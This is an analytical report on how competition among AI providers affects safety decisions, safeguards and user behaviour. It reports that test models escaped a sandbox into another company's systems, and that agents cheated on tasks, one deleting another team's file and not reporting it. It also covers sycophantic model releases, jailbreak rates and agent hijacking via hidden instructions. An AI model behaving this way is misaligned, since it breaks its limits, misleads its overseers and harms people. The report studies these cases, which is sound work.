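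A reputation for trustworthiness also seems to win fewer customers than expected. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, but only 7% of all users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it.

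Users react more visibly to problems they experience themselves. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release with a negative reception. One theme in the complaints was a new weekly usage limit. However, complaining is easier than leaving a provider, and people who post on Reddit are not typical customers.

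The evidence on business customers is more indirect. The premium they pay for closed models may partly reflect a demand for data security, but it does not show whether they would pay to protect third parties.

### Whether users want flattery

Safeguards can also make a product less pleasant. A model trained to please its users may become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them when it should not. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was so blatantly sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt that something was off, but it had released the update because users in early trials seemed to like it.

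In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth. The company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Some customers wanted the more agreeable product, but they also complained about GPT-5's answers and usage limits, so the protest does not show how much they wanted flattery itself. In the April episode, users responded well to flattery in a short trial but badly once they noticed it.

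In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference in an experiment with 1,500 people. Each participant faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and stated an initial inclination. Some then discussed the decision with a standard model and others with a version prompted to be more sycophantic. The standard model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's inclination, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely.

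Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though that result is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time, which is some evidence that companies are not competing to flatter users.

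The experiment did not test a model less sycophantic than the standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter about as much as users like, and a provider that made its model blunter could still lose customers. People who talk to a chatbot for company may also want something different from people deciding how to invest a small sum.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best-documented customer reaction to a safety decision began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was also labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which could prevent military vendors from working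 with it. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) links an immediate boycott of ChatGPT by some users to OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract. Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) cites daily figures from the tracking firm Sensor Tower. Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, and the app reached the top of Apple's chart.

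ChatGPT's audience shrank much less than the uninstall figure suggests. Its daily US users fell 13% that Saturday, but much of this was probably a normal weekend dip, since in early March the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a post in the commentary newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, estimated that losing 10 million users would cost OpenAI about 0.33% of its annual revenue target.

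Claude's gains lasted, but it is hard to tell how much of them came from the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another tracking firm, put Claude's share of daily users among the leading US chatbot apps at roughly 4% in February and 10% in March, a rise that an Apptopia executive called "a step function, not a trend line". The next brief gives 1.5% for January and 13.1% for April. Claude's share therefore grew about 2.7-fold in the month that ended with the dispute and 2.5-fold in the month after it. Before the dispute came to a head, the app had also climbed most of the way up Apple's chart from 124th place in late January. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by adding a feature that imports a user's history from other assistants.

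ChatGPT's decline also began before the boycott. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January, or about 2 percentage points a month. Over the next three months it fell by 2.4 points a month, to 38.1%, so the boycott may have sped up the decline slightly.

Many of the people who tried Claude seem to have kept using it. Apptopia's July 2026 brief, *GenAI Chatbots*, found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month. In the other three app pairings it examined, users spent more time in their old app. The dispute may have introduced new users to Claude, who may then have stayed because of its quality.

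Anthropic's refusal protected people who were not its customers, so the episode counts against the view that customers reward a company only for protecting them. But domestic surveillance could also affect customers, and Trump's description of Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" gave people a political reason to choose a side. OpenAI's contract had similar limits on military use, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but customers could follow the public quarrel much more easily than they could compare the two contracts.

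Around the same time, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. That change matters more for catastrophic risk than a surge in downloads, but the app still reached first place. Customers seem to reward safety decisions that make the news, so providers have little reason to spend money on precautions that nobody hears about.

The Pentagon, the largest customer in the dispute, wanted fewer safeguards. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described its fast-tracked move to other models. The Pentagon finished removing Claude about eight months after the dispute began, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. The work took about two months longer than planned because so many systems relied on Claude. If a buyer this determined needs months to switch,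 an ordinary company may tolerate many faults before it leaves. The Pentagon is an unusual customer because the government can punish a supplier as well as drop it, but Anthropic did lose a contract over safeguards that protect outsiders. Anthropic's total revenue still grew rapidly that spring.

Customers can react weakly when a product harms other people, as they did with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In January 2026 it drew worldwide criticism because people were using it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Its share of daily users in the United States still rose from 8% in September 2025 to more than 15% in February 2026, by Apptopia's count. The scandal may have slowed that growth, but monthly figures are too coarse to show it, especially as about half of casual users stop using AI apps in any given month. Grok's daily users fell by 28% between April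 and June, but this was probably too late to be a response to the images.

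## What companies have done under competition

Customers give providers only a weak and uneven reason to protect outsiders, so a lot depends on how providers respond to competition. People cite the six decisions below most often in this argument. The first three are cases where a company loosened a commitment or tested less, and the last three are cases where it held something back.

| Date | Decision | Reason the company gave | Best other explanation |
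| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival would already have raised the risk | OpenAI wanted freedom to change rules for models that did not exist yet |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly cuts testing before release from months to days | Automated tests are faster | Each new model was a smaller step from the last one |
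| February 2026 | Anthropic narrows its promise to delay dangerous models | Stopping alone could make the world less safe | The old promise might have been impossible to keep |
| By September 2026 | Meta delays its Muse agent | Safety | The product was unfinished |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Security and monitoring had to catch up with its models | Its models had just broken into another company's systems |
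| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model and holds back new releases | It had raised its standards for security and alignment | The delay fell in a natural gap between training runs |

In their policies and in OpenAI's August statement, the two companies refer to other developers in general and do not blame a particular rival.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

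A passage on marginal risk relaxes this rule. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse but much weaker for accidents. If a rival's model will explain weapon making to anyone who asks, people whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead, so the refusal protects few people. But if a rival's agent breaks into computers by mistake, an OpenAI agent that does the same adds to the damage. The clause covers both kinds of risk, so a lot depends on how strictly OpenAI's leaders judge the effect on overall risk.

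OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That condition still ties OpenAI's minimum level of protection to that of the least careful company. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the other developer's stopped 30%, OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 40% and still meet the condition.

In the same revision, OpenAI also added a report on safeguards for each dangerous model and began to track whether its models could speed up AI research, but it removed persuasion from the categories the framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said that such harms do not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage policies deal with them.

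The clause permits OpenAI to cut its safeguards, but OpenAI may never do so, so the clause is evidence only of what it expected competition to do. OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if it is used.

### Shorter testing

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI's new risk framework appeared just after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that month that testers now had days for work that used to take months, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. Some of GPT-4's testers had been given six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

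OpenAI's framework supports part of each account. It gives more frequent releases as a reason to automate testing, and explains that reasoning models can improve with less new training than before. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follows if a group of OpenAI leaders asks for it.

A company can spend less time testing each model without testing less overall. One release a year with six months of testing and twelve releases with two weeks each both add up to about half a year. But with only two weeks of testing, a fault that takes two months to find would reach the public unless it had already shown up in an earlier model. The size of the change between models therefore matters, because most of the earlier testing still applies if each model differs only slightly from its predecessor.

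The pace of releases is partly a response to rivals, so if a provider attributes shorter testing to more frequent releases, competition may still be an indirect cause. Providers publish many test results but seldom say when testing began and ended, so outsiders cannot check whether testing time shrinks when a rival is about to launch.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 version also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. A footnote in the 2025 text allowed for an exception if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

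The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 turned the exception into the general rule. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It leaves three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
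- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- In a close race where even one competitor is careless or secretive, it makes no promise to delay.

The last situation is the most likely one in a competitive market. The evidence has to cover every rival, even if most of them are careful. If there are five rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of having shown convincingly that its model is safe, the chance that all five have done so is 33%.

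Anthropic's stated reason is a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Of the three cases of loosening, this is the one most directly attributed to competition by the company. However, Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected.

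A good alternative explanation is that even a monopolist would hesitate to keep a promise to stop until its security was strong enough, because that could mean stopping for years. For the most capable models, the new policy recommends security that could withstand attacks by well-funded states, and Anthropic calls its own research towards unprecedented security a "moonshot". Anthropic also said it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The dispute with the Pentagon, which Axios mentioned as context, is a less likely cause, because the Pentagon objected to limits on military use and this policy is about catastrophic risk.

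The revision also added work for Anthropic, which now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals. Its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve any decision to go ahead that is justified largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic may well spend more on staff and reports than before while accepting less delay.

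OpenAI's revision had the same mix of more reporting and faster testing. One would expect roughly this mix under competitive pressure, because reporting doesn't give rivals an immediate opening the way a delay does. By July, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and the latest version (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's pause

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

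On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also required stronger isolation for any work in which a model writes and runs code, and many jobs involving Astra could not resume until they met the new standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

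The pause shows that a provider in a close race can stop some of its most valuable work. But it followed a serious accident, and a company with no rivals would also have stopped, if only to limit its legal exposure. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave it another reason to stop, since it requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of the work, but it did so on preliminary evidence, earlier than the framework required.

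The pause had little effect on OpenAI's products. Three days after announcing it, OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Sol, and by September it was selling Astra. The company mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach alone had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power, which is little for a company of this size. Leaving training plans idle could have cost much more, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much.

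Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that a lab should have enough time to meet a reasonable standard, however many weeks that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, names market pressure as one factor that will determine how long such efforts last. It also lists four people with leading roles in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI.

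### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

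He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The two figures are compatible because six weeks is the delay to one training run at one company, whereas the forecasters estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continued during the delay. The forecast comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, and the forecasters want a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. But even if their estimate is too low by a factor of five, the public gains about two weeks at most from a step that could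 lose Anthropic much of its lead. Similarly, in Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only a quarter of what a common rule would.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Olle Häggström harshly criticizes the length of this period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants from the whole industry would delay it by 126 days. These delays are longer than the two or three days for the pretraining delay, partly because the wait applies again after each new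 model. They are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic fell behind OpenAI by less than it seemed, and its behavior fits the formal models in which a firm slows down when its rival does.

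The staff transfers are harder to explain as routine, because people who build models are scarce and rivals compete hard to hire them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from model development to security, alignment and monitoring in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

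Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not expect the company to lose many customers because of the delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Some investors may have bought because they took the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

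The pause on releases could eventually cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it directly gives up sales. The cost is low as long as Anthropic's existing models sell well, but it would rise sharply if a rival released a clearly better model. That would test whether Anthropic can hold back under pressure.

### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's delay is the weakest of the three cases of restraint because the main account of it is Zuckerberg's September post. Software companies often postpone products that do not work well enough, and a faulty agent would have driven away its first users, so the delay does not show that Meta would wait to protect people who are not its customers.

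Less than a month after his post, Meta released models that matched those of the leading companies. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because coordination fails if one party refuses to take part. OpenAI had delayed part of its training before then and Anthropic announced its delay afterwards, so her conclusion went too far in ruling out small delays. It may still hold for a slowdown long enough for a company to lose its position.

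### What is known about safety spending

No provider publishes annual figures for its safety spending under a constant definition. The available evidence is a handful of promises, leaks and single figures, each measured differently.

OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

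Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the pledged share of its computing capacity would have fallen quickly, because the pledge was a fixed quantity. If the company had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, the 20 pledged units would have gone from 20% of the total to 2%.

Critics of the industry tend to cite the falling share of resources that goes to safety, while companies tend to cite the rising amount. Both can be true of the same budget. If a company's research computing grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the part for safety grows from 10 to 40, safety has four times the resources but less than half its former share. Testing takes a fixed quantity of resources, so the amount is the better measure for it. Monitoring needs grow with use, so a falling share would leave more agents unmonitored.

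In its August statement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This estimate applies only to the monitored work and is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of all its computing, monitoring would use 5% of the total. That is still a large recurring expense, and it grows with the amount of work monitored.

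Staff numbers are just as incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained. Google DeepMind's alignment team reported in the same month that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The two companies faced the same market, but safety staff shrank at one and grew at the other, so differences in leadership must explain much of what they did. Departures from one company also need not shrink the industry's total, because people may join a competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic.

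Anthropic's own claims are vague. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to risks, and in November that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He gave no figure for the first claim. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose its total research and development spending but not the share that goes to safety, so going public did not oblige Anthropic to provide one.

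### How safety frameworks spread

Under Amodei's "race to the top" theory, rivals should copy each other's good practices. Safety frameworks are the best test of this because each has a publication date. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

Meta's 17-month delay in adopting a framework was long for this industry. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within a few months of its release, and a policy document is much cheaper to produce than a model. Meta was evidently under less pressure to have a framework than DeepSeek was to have a reasoning model.

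Even the 17 months may overstate the effect of competition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs the same month, and xAI released a draft. The deadline explains this timing better than pressure from customers or recruits does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the promise was made, so it is more plausible that Anthropic's example influenced them.

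Companies borrowed from each other's safety documents. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta had published its framework only ten weeks earlier, so a company that published late could still improve the practice of one that had published early.

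Exceptions seem to have spread in the same way. Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals dates from October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. Each company may have reached the idea independently, since it follows from thinking about what a rival could do. But once one respected developer has such a clause, others can adopt it with less damage to their reputations.

Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a written version of the race to the top. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. A race on those terms would spread inexpensive improvements, such as a better filter design. It would do less for precautions that delay a release by months, which put a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage.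 Amodei also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a safety-minded company has more influence on others when it leads but speeds up the whole field by leading.

A company can publish a safety framework without spending money on safeguards. Companies have imitated each other's frameworks, and GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on them.

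### Why announced decisions are a skewed sample

Companies choose which decisions to announce and when. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay when he was arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic announced its own delay 11 days after its shares began trading, in an essay that also proposed legislation. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale, and a few days before that, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The delays can still be real, but companies have good reasons to publicise them at certain moments, and an unannounced delay at another time would never enter the record.

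The evidence that companies have loosened their safety practices is also biased. A company that changes a published policy has to post the new text, so outsiders notice. The public learns that a company gave testers a week less or left a safety post vacant only if someone talks to a reporter. Unhappy employees talk more than contented ones, and more is known about companies that many people have left. OpenAI may therefore appear so often in these stories partly because it has many former employees.

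Companies' stated reasons also call for caution. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise can blame competition, because saying that others would do worse sounds better than admitting that the promise costs too much. Anthropic's policy is strong evidence that its leaders wanted readers to see the change as a response to rivals, but weaker evidence that they would have kept the old promise without competition.

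Statements by employees avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing down together. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Many of them presumably own shares that gain value from fast progress, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) attributes some of the pressure to OpenAI's and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public, since both companies needed a steady supply of better models to justify their valuations.

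Such statements make it likely that the pressure is real, but they do not show how many weeks of testing or how much computing power has been lost to it. Measuring that would require routine records of every release, including the uneventful ones. Without them, nobody can tell whether a company that announces a six-week delay for one model has cut six weeks of testing from its others without saying so.

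## Safeguards in released text and image products

Outsiders can test a released model without relying on its provider's announcements, and several groups now publish such tests. The results do not show a general decline in safeguards as prices fell. Models from the most careful providers have become harder to misuse, while some rivals' models are still easy to misuse. Most of the tests began in 2025 or 2026, so they are better for ranking providers than for showing how safeguards changed as competition grew.

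### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, which Tegmark leads, set 37 indicators in six domains and gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

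| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for current harms | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not graded |

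The index mostly measures policies, procedures and disclosure. Five of the domains cover risk assessment, safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, governance and information sharing. Only the current harms domain mainly measures results, but the reviewers combined its four sets of benchmark scores with their views on privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military contracts. The behavior of a company's models therefore determines less than a sixth of its overall score.

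Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has a better grade than Meta for current harms, but Meta is ahead overall because it has published a safety framework, does more testing and discloses more. Meta's D- for current harms also reflects a jury's findings about children on its social platforms, which have little to do with how its language models respond to dangerous requests.

Of the eight companies that appear in both editions, four have had their grades fall since winter 2025, and only Meta's has risen. This is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than it appears, because OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which can lower a company's grade even if the company has changed nothing.

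In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, Anthropic led with a C and the other five companies got a D+ or less, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both risen to a C+. Tegmark still said that month, in an interview carried by Magzter, that the lack of regulation puts companies "in a race to the bottom against each other".

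The timing of price changes does not fit a simple link between cheap tokens and weak safeguards. According to YipitData, the prices customers paid fell sharply in the second half of 2025, before the better grades came out, and barely changed in the months before the worse ones. Providers may have competed harder on ability than on price in early 2026, in which case price is a poor measure of the competitive pressure they faced.

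### Tests of how models behave

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures behavior directly. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs new models on benchmarks that it keeps private. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For agents, it reports how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. These are its results for three closed models from November 2026:

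| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI released Astra and Sol on the same day as part of the GPT-6 generation, which allows an unusually clean comparison of an expensive model with a cheaper one. At launch, Sol's input tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's. Sol fails more often than Astra on all three tests, but by less than one percentage point. The gap between either model and Neon is much larger, which suggests that the developer matters more than the price.

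A public contest that Gray Swan ran the same month supports the same conclusion. Thousands of people tried to break 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, was the hardest to break, failing on 0.3% of attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, was the easiest, failing on 11.4%.

Relying on this tracker alone for OpenAI's rank would be unwise because Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports a test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. The cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four closed frontier models. FAR.AI also found that competitors already use defenses against every weakness it identified.

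Zuckerberg expects the market to punish faults like cheating, because the customer pays for work that the agent did not do. Providers still differ widely. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, while OpenAI and Anthropic agents had the seven best scores. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The tests give agents a chance to take shortcuts, so the everyday rate is presumably lower. If customers do punish cheating, they had not done so quickly enough to keep Google from releasing the model.

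The record is longer for biology, where SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers, going back to 2022. Experts wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse when a member of the public asks them, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The models refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous questions. Most answered nearly all of the harmless ones, and none answered fewer than 75%. The harmless questions that strict models refused were mostly close to dangerous topics, so a provider can refuse most dangerous questions without turning away many ordinary customers.

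SecureBio also found that providers changed safeguards in models they had already released. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% after Google began blocking some requests outside the model, and its performance on harmless questions did not drop. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. All four providers were selling in the same market during this period, so market pressure alone cannot explain why their refusal rates changed differently. Weekly tests matched to the dates of rivals' launches and price cuts would measure that pressure much better than a grade every six months.

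The newest comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. Because the index counts both, a model cannot reach the top by refusing everything. The index dates from December 2026, so it has no trend yet. It leaves nonconsensual sexual images to a later version, although they are among the clearest cases of harm to people who are not customers.

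### Cheap, open-weight and Chinese models

In 2025 NIST, the US federal standards agency, compared three inexpensive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. When testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers 95 to 100% of the time and the American models 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST also found DeepSeek's agents far more prone to hijacking, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document.

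NIST found that one of the American models did work of similar quality for 35% less, on average, than the best DeepSeek model. A buyer who chose DeepSeek over that model therefore got weaker safeguards without saving money.

By the summer of 2026 the best Chinese models had improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the NIST center that tests AI, examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The results were mixed:

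- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without the public tricks.
- It never refused in ten tasks where it worked as an agent to turn software flaws into working attacks and nobody stated a malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.
- None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Against attacks that a program kept adapting, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

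These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a low price. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on, as customers get them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters and did not test Z.ai's paid service. This is a fair test of what a criminal could get by downloading a model, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safety training, but a poor test of how much Z.ai spends on protecting the service it sells.

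Openness does not fully explain the differences in safeguards either. The American models in the 2025 comparison did far better as a group than DeepSeek, even though they included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Size and age explain some of the variation in SecureBio's results, since many of the models that seldom refused were small or old. They explain less about GLM-5.2, which had weaker safeguards than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 even though it came out four months later and has similar hacking ability.

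A provider's home country is also a weak explanation, since the French company Mistral has the lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's index. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese products, because its work is part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

The evidence on open-weight models in general is mixed. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests, and that even the best of them refused less than half of the dangerous questions in SecureBio's tests. But *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* finds them generally on par with closed models except in biology. The findings may differ because each group compares different models. A few closed frontier models have the strongest safeguards, while many ordinary closed models are no safer than open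 ones.

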